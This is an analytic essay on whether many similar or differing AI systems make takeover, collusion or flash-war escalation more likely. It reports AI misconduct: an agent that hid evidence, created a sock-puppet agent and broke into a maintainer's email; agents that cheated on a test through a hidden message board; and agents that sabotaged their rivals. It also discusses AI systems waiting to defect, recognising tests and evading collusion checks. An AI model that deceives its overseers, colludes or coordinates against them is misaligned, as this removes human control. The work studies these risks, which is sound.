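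Even identical systems can conflict if they serve different users, as with the two copies loyal to rival states. Defenders accept this but regard it as a dispute between people who have AI assistants. They expect it to be less dangerous than bargaining with a misaligned system, because people seldom carry out extreme threats. That is not very reassuring when those people command nuclear forces. Similar designs might help the two sides verify each other's promises, but they would also make threats more credible.

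The longest dispute has been over whether there would be warnings. Critics argue that the joint power of many systems should grow gradually, as the power of one system does. In their view, long before AI systems could overthrow a government, some could steal a company's money, and a few would try and get caught. They point out that people constantly deceive one another even though they can't take over the world.

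Defenders answer that a long silence doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. To take over, systems need the strength to win, the skill to deceive and the judgement to know when they are strong enough. If deception and judgement develop before strength, systems can keep quiet until they are able to win, so the first serious attempt will probably succeed, even if all three grow smoothly.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because the critics accept that a failed takeover may never happen. One critic estimated a 20% chance of seeing one, against 90% for lesser offences such as embezzlement by an AI system. Both estimates assume that abilities grow without jumps and that nobody solves the problem in time. The two sides still disagree about whether lesser offences would occur and whether these would make people much more careful.

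AI systems have committed lesser offences, one of which Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, described in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. This is evidence against the claim that deceptive systems will give no warning, but we can infer much less from it about systems that are better at judging when they would get caught.

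How developers respond to such warnings may matter more than whether they get them. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, pointed out that a system trained not to repeat an offence may learn not to misbehave, or may learn only to avoid misbehaviour that people can detect and punish. He couldn't tell which lesson ordinary training would produce. In the second case, each small failure that developers train away makes the remaining systems more patient, and even systems that began with quite different habits could learn to wait.

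### How automation could fail all at once

Similar systems could also fail together without planning to. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano rejected the familiar picture of one powerful, malicious AI system surprising its creators. He was more concerned about a "correlated automation failure", which would develop in four steps.

The first is growing reliance. AI systems come to run factories, make most trades, write most computer code and monitor one another. People can no longer follow the details, so they select systems by results. This may favour systems that seek influence, since influence helps with almost any task. People correct the small failures they notice, but eventually society depends on the systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees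 would be hard to undo, because there would be no alternative to them and they could prevent people from undoing it.

A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, then pushes a few systems into conditions unlike their training conditions, where nobody has established how they behave. Some of them break down, and others may no longer have an incentive to behave well, because the people who would have punished them have lost control. These failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions until the damage is beyond repair.

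This sequence combines a common cause with a cascade, because the systems share a weakness but the disturbance reaches them one after another. Differences between the systems would help only if some of them kept working in conditions that caused the rest to fail.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano added an account of why systems might join in deliberately. A lone system that misbehaves will usually fail, because other AI systems will oppose it or alert people. If the systems could win by acting together, though, joining a takeover makes sense for each if and only if the others join too. It is therefore stable for all of them to behave or for all of them to defect, because each does what it expects the rest to do. The systems need not share a goal, since each could simply want control of the mechanism that issues its own rewards, so his version depends less on similar goals than the argument about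 patient systems does.

Similarity could make the change abrupt. Suppose each of ten systems will defect once it has seen three others do so. One or two defections lead to nothing, and the systems look safe. If a cyberattack then disables the safeguards on three systems and all three defect, the other seven follow immediately. Now suppose the systems differ, so that one defects unprompted, another after seeing one defection, another after two, and so on up to nine. The first defection can lead all ten to defect without any cyberattack. But if the second system had been slightly more cautious and had waited for two defections, the process would have stopped after one. Varied systems can still all defect, but variety gives people a chance to see a defection that doesn't spread.

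Christiano described outcomes like these as plausible but not very likely, with probabilities in the tens of percent. He expected smaller oddities first, such as a system disabling a server, and said he would be surprised to see AI systems take over a single country beforehand. Carl Shulman, another researcher, had already suggested a less uniform outcome in reply to Christiano's essay. In his example, AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remain under human control, and the world becomes a mix of both kinds of state.

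Christiano seems to have revised his timing since then more than his reasoning. In the Hinton Lectures, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers did not slow down. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

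The 2019 essay and the 2023 talk were about an economy that already depended on many kinds of AI systems, but the later scenario starts inside one AI company. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from the podcast in which a group of agents gains control of the company and escapes. The group becomes billions of copies, which take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the American government. This scenario does not require society to have handed over its factories or armies first. Similarity matters even more here than in the older story, because the billions of systems that act together all come from one developer.

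Christiano also described how differences between people could help such a group. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Having many governments and companies therefore doesn't guarantee a useful variety of responses, even if each would oppose a takeover it recognised.

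### What the view predicts

If similarity is the main danger, a flaw that causes serious failures in one developer's model should soon turn up in its competitors' models, especially where they used the same alignment techniques. This should happen more often as independently built models become more alike, which researchers have begun to measure.

The two views also differ on when attacks would come. If systems strike because they fear rivals, attacks should cluster around the release of stronger competitors and the replacement of old versions. If similar systems wait for a shared opportunity, replacements should not trigger attacks, and the risk should be highest during wars, large cyberattacks and other times when people are least able to respond.

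A falling number of incidents should be only weak evidence of safety, because it could mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their systems had become similar and capable enough to wait. To tell which, developers would have to examine the systems directly or test them in conditions where misbehaviour appears likely to succeed. Such tests are becoming less reliable because, as Christiano noted in the lectures, AI systems can now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

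## The view that many differing AI systems restrain one another

If developers can't tell whether a capable system is trustworthy or just waiting for a chance to misbehave, they can have other systems check its work. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that this would make even untrustworthy superintelligent systems safe to use. The usual objection is that the systems would secretly cooperate against their users, but Drexler thinks designers can prevent this fairly easily if the systems differ enough and their work is suitably arranged.

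He would divide a large task, such as planning a country's power grid, among many systems. Several would compete to write proposals, and others to find faults in them. People would choose a plan after hearing the criticism. Specialised systems would then carry it out in small steps while others monitored the budget and the safety rules. Human organisations already work roughly this way.

Drexler argues that collusion is harder when there are many systems, when they have different histories and opposing objectives, and when they can communicate only through a few channels. He adds that it is harder when each system makes a single decision rather than a long series, when the systems know little about their wider situation, and when a single informer can expose the plot. To see how much a single informer matters, suppose that ten critics examine a harmful proposal and each has a 70% chance of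 keeping quiet about the harm. If their choices are independent, all ten keep quiet only about 3% of the time, but if they are copies that always make the same choice, all ten keep quiet 70% of the time.

The scheme relies on bounded tasks. A system answers one question and stops, and it remembers nothing of earlier questions, so it can't build trust with an accomplice. Designers can deny the systems a shared clock, which makes a joint move hard to time. They can also rerun a saved copy many times with small changes to see whether its answer depends on who seems to be watching. A system that can't tell a rerun from the real occasion risks being caught whenever it lies.

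Drexler's argument is much narrower than a claim that any group of differing AI systems is safe. The ten early-warning systems described earlier would meet few of his conditions. They watch one another's forces every day, they may remember past crises, and two or three of them could start a war without the rest. His argument gives more support to a deliberately designed mix of systems than to one that arises from competition between states or companies.

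Drexler also accepts that somebody incompetent or malicious may deploy a dangerous system however well the others behave. He would therefore use the checked systems to design and build defences before stronger hostile systems exist. Competing AI teams would fight simulated wars, with one side looking for ways to seize power and the other for ways to stop it. The defenders would have the first move and could gather far more physical resources than a later attacker, which would limit the effect of anything a hostile system planned.

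### A balance of power in the wider world

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a more political case. In what he calls a "Singleton" world, safety depends on one extremely powerful AI system, whose builders must be trustworthy and happen to finish first. In a "Plural" world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam concedes that the Plural world would have accidents and malicious use. But he places the burden of proof on those who want a single system, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

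One reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make anyone safer. The historical argument is weak on this point because, although plural societies have survived many crimes and mistakes, hardly any of their members could have killed millions of people alone.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which one AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. His main objection is that the leading system in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He tries to show that defenders could cope even with such weapons.

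Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that instant tests could cut it threefold because infected people would know to stay at home, and that stronger immune defences could cut it 1.5-fold. If the effects multiply, the total reduction is 18-fold. A disease as contagious as measles, which one patient might otherwise pass to 15 people, would then spread to fewer than one person per patient and die out. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI system that already had a comfortable position to lose.

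Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour defence in the long run, because developers with good bug-finding AI can repair their software before they release it. To defend against a superhumanly persuasive AI system, he wants each person to have a slightly less capable one that analyses what they are told and is loyal only to them. A single dominant system would remove these protections. If it became misaligned, nobody else would have the means to resist it. Buterin calls his own arguments speculative, though no more so than the scenario.

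The attempt to build a dominant system could also start a war by itself. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that rival powers already hold weapons that could destroy civilisation, and may use them first if they believe one project is about to take over. This would again be pre-emption, but prompted by the prospect of a single AI system taking charge.

Some researchers would encourage AI systems to disagree. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes work by Hector Zenil and colleagues, who argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. They told some AI systems to put human welfare first, others to put the environment first and others to hold no particular values, then used provocative ethical questions to push them towards extremes. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions,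 but also hard to correct once they went wrong. Open-source models moved more easily and expressed a wider range of views, which the researchers regard as a source of resilience. However, an argument that can move a model away from a harmful position can presumably also move it towards one. The experiment tested only what the models would say, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with weapons or money.

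### Yudkowsky's reply to Drexler

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, rejects the idea that people could keep such systems divided. He considers it hubris to think that people could get twenty systems, all much smarter than any human, to betray one another when all of them would do better by cooperating. The systems might not need to exchange messages. Each could model the range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if it judged them likely enough to do the same.

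In his view, people could not join such a pact because they can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough. If they could predict it, they could bargain safely with one system and wouldn't need twenty.

Drexler answered that examples of successful collusion don't refute his proposal. To dismiss it, critics would have to show that practically every arrangement of AI systems would collude, because he needs only one workable arrangement that would not. He also argued that if the systems could deduce whatever their designers had withheld, they would deduce that there were auditors and competitors unlike themselves, and conclude that collusion was risky.

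Yudkowsky granted that some set of twenty systems would fail to collude, but questioned whether current training methods could produce it. He found it easier to believe that weaker systems would fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them in the six months or so before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that people could use them to build the defences, since systems that are weak by Yudkowsky's standards may still be excellent at engineering and planning.

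Yudkowsky would rather give one system a single engineering problem and set an alarm to go off if it starts thinking about minds. Systems that have to catch one another lying must think about deception all the time, and he doesn't want an AI system to have that skill. This is a drawback of Drexler's scheme. Whether the scheme is worthwhile despite this depends on how well the systems can predict one another, which may change as they improve. An intermediate position is that large, carefully designed groups could resist collusion, but two very capable systems debating each other probably would not.

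### Why differing goals need not make systems enemies

One defender of having many AI systems argued that systems with ambitious, unrelated goals are in a zero-sum game, because only one of them can end up controlling the universe. In such a game, one side's gain is always the other's equal loss, so the two sides have nothing to gain from cooperating.

The table tests this claim for two systems, A and B. Each entry gives an outcome's value to A, then its value to B.

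| Outcome | Unrelated goals | Exactly opposite goals |
|---|---|---|
| A gains control | 100, 0 | 100, −100 |
| B gains control | 0, 100 | −100, 100 |
| Both are destroyed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A coin flip decides who gains control | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A wants paperclips and B wants pencils. A doesn't care how many pencils there are, so a victory for B is no worse for A than destruction. The coin flip is worth 50 to each system, and even a 1% chance of control would be better than nothing. If B instead wants there to be as few paperclips as possible, B's victory is worse for A than destruction. The coin flip is then worth no more to either system than destruction, so neither has any reason to accept it. Yudkowsky thought developers were nowhere near able to set two systems' goals precisely enough to make them exact opposites.

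Two systems with unrelated goals may therefore want to act together if people might otherwise switch them both off. They could agree to remove the people first and then flip the coin. This kind of coordinated defection by agreement doesn't require similar designs or a common goal.

The defender replied that mutual destruction was very unlikely and that somebody would eventually win. Without the row for mutual destruction, the two values in the middle column always add up to 100, so each system can gain only at the other's expense. Humanity is then a third contender, and A might be as willing to side with people as with B.

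But people would need something to offer. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), one participant imagined an AI system helping people defeat two rival systems in return for 80% of all future resources. Otherwise, the three AI systems would split the resources equally. If that split were certain, the system would do better to accept the human offer as long as it had at least a 42% chance of receiving its 80%. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, doubted that humanity could credibly offer so much. Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't hold the AI system to its promise, because it could sabotage any tools it gave them for checking.

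The deal between the AI systems isn't secure either. The system that loses the coin flip gets nothing, so it will do better to fight if it has any chance of winning. This is the commitment problem again, and a division of resources that each side could defend would probably be easier to keep. The table shows why both systems might want a deal, but not that they could enforce one. If the deal collapses only after people have lost control, though, its weakness may be little help to them.

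The outlook for humans is better if some of the systems partly share human values. Two systems might both want to preserve humanity, but one might want to abolish pleasure and the other to increase it. They could compromise by preserving humanity and leaving pleasure alone, which most people would prefer to a victory for either.

### Tests with pricing agents

Researchers can't yet test Drexler's scheme with superintelligent systems, but they have tested whether differences between language models prevent a milder kind of collusion. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four cheap models from different companies set prices in a simulated market with four sellers. The models could not communicate. If three sellers charged the monopoly price, the fourth could raise its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34 by undercutting them.

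Four copies of Claude nevertheless captured 79% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, and four copies of Gemini captured 72%. DeepSeek captured 24%, and GPT captured none because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model markets. Only the market with one seller from each company was less collusive than the single-model average. Mixtures that included Gemini tended to be more collusive because it opened with high prices. Two GPT sellers kept any market from settling. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that mixed groups of sellers were not always less prone to collusion.

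In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents' goals, market data, number and model size. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about the market. With three patient agents the markup was 36%, with four it was 11%, and with five it was 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the large model led and the small one followed.

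These results fit Drexler's conditions fairly well. Larger numbers, differing objectives and unequal information all weakened collusion, but using models from different companies often did not. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while an instruction not to collude did not. The reductions in collusion may not carry over to systems that are better at predicting one another. The cases where collusion persisted are harder to dismiss, because a more capable system should find it easier to collude without communicating, as cheap models already do.

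### The price of moral diversity

Even if differing systems don't unite against people, their differences have a downside. Forethought assesses this downside among people who would hold power after a very rapid advance in AI, and much of the analysis should also apply to powerful AI systems with differing goals.

The main benefit of diversity is that it allows trade. Suppose that each holder of power values some shared good at only a thousandth of what they value most. No holder would contribute to the shared good alone, but if more than 1,000 holders agree to contribute equally, each gets more value from the total than they gave up. A larger group is also more likely to include someone with unusually good values, who could trade for distant resources that the others hardly want. People who hold power may also think more carefully about their values if their equals argue with them. Forethought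 expects most of that last benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred holders.

But diversity also makes conflict more likely and coordination harder. A larger group is more likely to include one of the rare "destroyers" described earlier, or somebody reckless enough to threaten a catastrophe to extort concessions. In Forethought's simple models, the ideal number of power holders is between 10,000 and a million if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do. In the model that combines rare good actors with destroyers, adding more power holders stops helping at about 10,000. These figures depend heavily on guesses, and Forethought's best guess is that the true ideal is higher, because the models leave out other reasons to spread power widely.

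The models concern the long-term value of the future, so the number of differing AI systems that best avoids a sudden crisis could be much lower than the number they favor. Trade requires many parties with enough time to make deals and some way to enforce them, whereas a single party can cause a crisis by acting before the others can respond. A million copies of three AI models would also be less diverse than a million people.

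### When rivals can restrain one another

Having many AI systems protects people only if the systems do not form a coalition against them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends limiting the power and computing resources that any single agent or group of agents can gather. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the researcher Abram Demski pointed out that if all the best AI systems were allied, they could also do harm quietly by producing poor defences. He doubted that even thousands of leading AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Tom Davidson suggested asking an AI system for the fifty most promising defensive projects and comparing its list with one from human experts, because a missing good idea would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people would probably disagree about what an omission meant.

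Defence also has to keep pace with attack. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, traces optimists' belief that rival AIs will restrain one another to an assumption that defensive AI will be at least as smart as attacking AI. Buterin adds that defence would fail if the attacker controlled every police force and army, could break into all defences at once, or persuaded people that they don't need any. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be enough for a misaligned system to win. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned system, but he expects alignment work to delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lead mattered less, since a takeover might need years of physical construction.

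Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI system to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example is a good reason to expect defences to arrive late, though they can still help if people survive the first attack.

Rival AI systems can't help once one of them has done irreversible harm. They can reverse a fraudulent payment or isolate a hacked server, but they can't undo a missile strike. The threat of retaliation may deter a system from launching a missile, but if deterrence fails, retaliation brings more systems into the fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) notes that one AI system that sees a benefit in a takeover could trigger a confrontation that draws in others.

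A check on an irreversible act therefore has to come before the act. Each state could require three differing systems to approve a strike, so that any one could veto it. If each system wrongly approves 1% of the time and their errors are independent, all three do so one time in a million. Across ten states, the chance of at least one mistaken strike falls from 9.6% with one system each to 0.001%. If the three systems share half of their errors, in the sense used earlier, each state's risk of a mistaken strike falls only from 1% to about 0.5%. Requiring all three to approve also makes a state more likely to fail to respond to a real attack, since any one system's mistake can block the response.

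## The view that fast reactions between systems matter more than their opinions

Some researchers argue that sudden escalation depends less on what AI systems value or believe than on how quickly and strongly each one reacts to the others. They regard the pressure for speed as the main danger. A state that waits for three AI systems to approve a strike loses time, and if its rival can respond in seconds, it may drop that safeguard. Together, the systems could start a war even if each one served its owner well.

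A harmless version of such escalation occurred in 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. According to Hammond and colleagues, the programs kept changing their prices in response to each other. If, for illustration, one seller always charged 1% less than its rival and the other always charged 27% more, each round of changes would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, and a $100 book would reach $24 million in about 54 rounds. Either rule might make sense against a seller with a fixed price.

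The same arithmetic applies to two armed forces. If one answers every hostile act at half strength and the other at one and a half times the strength, each exchange multiplies the disturbance by 0.75, and it dies out. If the second force instead answers at three times the strength, each exchange multiplies the disturbance by 1.5, and after ten exchanges it is 58 times as large. The systems' opinions still matter in this model because they help determine how strongly each side responds. Speed determines whether anyone can step in, since governments have over a week to stop the fight if ten exchanges happen at one a day, but only ten seconds if they happen at one a second.

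### Flash war

A flash war is a conflict that escalates between automated military systems faster than people can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned of one in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Suppose two automated forces meet near a disputed border. One detects what looks like a hostile move and changes position, the other treats this as a threat and responds, and the first reacts in turn. The two forces may make hundreds more moves before an officer understands the first one.

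Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to call a timeout in war. Nobody has authority over both sides of a war the way an exchange has authority over all its traders. Either side can switch off its own systems, but it must then hope the enemy does the same.

Commanders may accept this risk because they fear being slower than the enemy. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly. Scharre expects competition to push people out of some kinds of combat even where officers would prefer to keep them. He imagines that several decades from now, swarms of thousands of drones could fight along an entire front while people give general directions.

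Scharre is particularly cautious about letting machines control escalation. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and trust the officer to work out what that means. He is not sure that AI systems would understand the consequences the same way. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that language models already seem able to reason about context and stakes, and that developers could train them to be cautious. That is a fair point about a single system's judgement, but it leaves open how two cautious systems would interpret each other's precautions.

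Keeping a person in charge of each decision might not help much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, gives the example of an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, on the border between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. The commander has only minutes to choose one, with no time to verify the report or consult existing plans, and so will probably trust the machine.

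Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into every side's military AI. The breaker would measure escalation by such things as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the total rose too quickly, all autonomous weapons would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance systems kept running so that commanders could see what was happening. Because an aggressor might try to achieve its aims without triggering the pause, they would also look for subtler signs of aggression and allow proportionate defence. They consider a lost skirmish better than a wider war. Their proposal still faces the commitment problem, because each state must believe that its enemy's weapons will stop.

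### How one act can bring in a hundred

When many systems watch one another, the outcome also depends on how much provocation each one needs. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The earlier example of ten AI systems that defect after seeing others defect is a small version of this model.

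Suppose each of 100 systems attacks once a certain number of others have attacked, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The system with a threshold of 0 attacks first, and all the others follow one by one. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, only the first system attacks. An observer might conclude that the first group was warlike and the second was peaceful apart from one rogue, although 99 of the 100 systems are the same in both groups.

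| Thresholds | Systems that act | Reactions between the first act and the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 | 100 | 99 |
| The same, but with the 1 raised to 2 | 1 | None |
| All at 50 | 0 | None |
| One at 0 and the other 99 at 1 | 100 | 1 |

If all the thresholds are 50, nobody acts. The group in the bottom row is almost as uniform but has much lower thresholds, so once one member acts, the rest follow together. If each reaction takes ten minutes, that whole group joins in within ten minutes, while the varied group in the top row takes sixteen and a half hours. Variety can therefore let a cascade spread through a whole group while also giving people more time to stop it.

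The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many systems will act. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and any system with a threshold at or below zero acts unprompted. If the standard deviation is 12, about two systems act unprompted and the cascade stops at about four. If it is 13, about three act unprompted and all 100 eventually join in. The average is the same, but enough systems now have low thresholds to set off those with higher ones. With a standard deviation of 50, about 31 systems act unprompted, but about ten never act.

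The information each system receives matters just as much. In the top row of the table, the cascade would stop after one attack if the system with a threshold of 1 failed to detect it. In the second row, the cascade would restart if every attack reached the systems through two channels and they counted it twice. The first attack would then look like two, so both systems with a threshold of 2 would attack, and the rest would follow. Even the 100 systems with thresholds of 50 are safe only while their information is accurate. If they all relied on one faulty data feed that reported fifty attacks, they would all attack at once, through a common cause rather than a cascade.

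Some real AI systems have used their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own, though they have no such tidy thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how a group of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents used filenames in an internal software store as a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so. OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

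This is weaker evidence of a cascade than it first appears. The agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may not have needed much persuasion. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks. Anderson cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to limit. But something in a shared environment, such as a company's code, can also trigger bad behaviour in all the agents at once. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family.

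### How good systems can make a bad group

Hammond and colleagues fit these dynamics into a wider taxonomy of what can go wrong between AI agents. Besides miscoordination and conflict, it includes collusion, in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. It also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

- Some agents know things that others don't.
- Small changes in a network of agents have large effects.
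- Training or competition favours harmful behaviour.
- Agents that adapt to one another become unstable.
- Agents can't trust one another or make reliable commitments.
- A group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Connections between agents create new security weaknesses.

These conditions are largely independent of what the agents want, so aligning each agent with its owner would not remove them.

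Hammond and colleagues call the fourth condition destabilising dynamics. Agents may amplify one another's acts, as the booksellers did, or cycle without settling. Their behaviour may become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different result. A group may also pass a tipping point, as the 100 systems did when the standard deviation of their thresholds rose from 12 to 13. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes normal as the number of agents grows, although Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among frontier AI systems. Most of the research they draw on concerns simple programs in small, abstract games.

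Differences between systems can add to the instability. A negotiating system that has practised against too few kinds of opponent may be dangerously overconfident when it meets an unfamiliar one. Ten independently built systems might therefore misread one another more often than ten copies of one system would. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could impose pauses, stagger the updates of important models or limit how many agents interact. These remedies are much easier to apply within one country's markets than between hostile armies.

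In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out each step. He compares them to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Any of them can lead the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up. His main example is economic competition, which pushes companies to automate until people lose control of production. It makes little difference whether software replaces managers or engineers first.

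Critch also describes a flash war in two versions. In both, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In the first version, each system automatically retaliates with everything it has. In the second, it reports to people who are under public orders to do the same. One country's system malfunctions, and everyone dies in both versions. Critch accepts that more reliable detectors would help, but he thinks the deeper cause is that each country deters threats by making threats, which would remain true whoever built the detectors. The two versions may differ more than he suggests, though, because a person can decide not to believe the alarm, as Petrov did.

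Critch doesn't think speed is essential. A slow war offers more chances to make peace, but two sides that reluctantly build ever deadlier robots could still wipe each other out over many years. One reader who admired the essay complained that it assumes companies always adopt the most efficient method, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. Another thought the essay distracted people from the greater danger of AI systems that pursue their own goals.

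*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a case in which differing values start the process. A hundred fishing boats get a radio report of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, some out of concern for the animals and others for fear of a fine, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. The next time, fewer boats may turn back, because the ninety have learned what they lose by doing so, even though nobody has threatened them. If ten out of a hundred armies gained an advantage by removing people from their decisions, the other ninety would be in the same position.

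Human captains have laws and reputations to worry about. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents have no comparable social fabric yet, and that people should work as seriously on the rules and incentives between agents as on the alignment of each model. Those rules and incentives would matter less if the agents were capable enough to see where their competition was leading and stop.

### Whether capable systems would foresee the disaster

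That possibility was debated in the comments under Critch's essay. Carl Shulman argued that most such disasters would not happen if AI systems really served their governments, because the systems would warn leaders that a conflict could kill them and everyone else in their countries. He added that only a handful of great powers would have to agree to slow down, and that these powers have so far avoided nuclear war. He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but he thought they probably would not.

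Jesse Clifton, who later co-wrote the taxonomy with Hammond, replied with a version of the flash war in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Governments hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are extremely good at them. The systems mean well but are poor at bargaining. They make hair-trigger commitments, promises to retaliate automatically as soon as some condition is met. They tell their governments about these commitments and sincerely persuade them that making them is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe.

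Something then triggers the commitments. The war moves too fast for leaders to intervene effectively, or they decide their best hope is to leave the AI systems in charge. Neither side can tell how determined the other is, so the systems go on fighting until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery. At every step, the leaders and the systems believe they are doing what is best for their own side.

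Shulman found it implausible that governments would need or choose to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He would expect an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining could still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but on average this should not surprise leaders, because their systems would have given them realistic odds.

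Clifton was less sure that leaders would judge the systems correctly. They might see an AI system outperform people in many other fields and assume it would do the same in war. Competition might also push them to use it before they had tested it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies in the past. Leaders might judge the systems well only if researchers had already built realistic simulations of conflict and tools for examining how AI systems reason about one another.

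Clifton also distinguished between being able to take back control and wanting to. Once a war had begun, leaders who could still switch the AI systems off might choose not to, because they believed that the systems were better at fighting it or that intervening would put their side at a fatal disadvantage.

Shulman's argument is strong against disasters that nobody foresees, but weaker against those that leaders see as a small risk. If a well-calibrated system estimated that a hair-trigger policy had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic war in any one crisis, a government might accept that risk to avoid looking weak. Over twenty crises, the risk would add up to 33%. An enemy may also believe a threat only if nobody can call it off, which gives governments a reason to delegate to automated systems even when they know that people would make better decisions.

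*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 that supports parts of both positions. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. The copies had the same training and very similar judgement, but they fought because their instructions conflicted and each misread the others' motives.

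The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. This is roughly what Shulman would hope for from better systems. But the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

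### How much armed forces have delegated

A flash war requires both sides to let machines take aggressive steps without waiting for a person. Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have allowed this for narrow defensive purposes, using systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, aircraft and artillery shells by themselves once a person has switched on the automatic mode. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that forces have rarely used these modes in combat.

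People who can override an automated system may not do so. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

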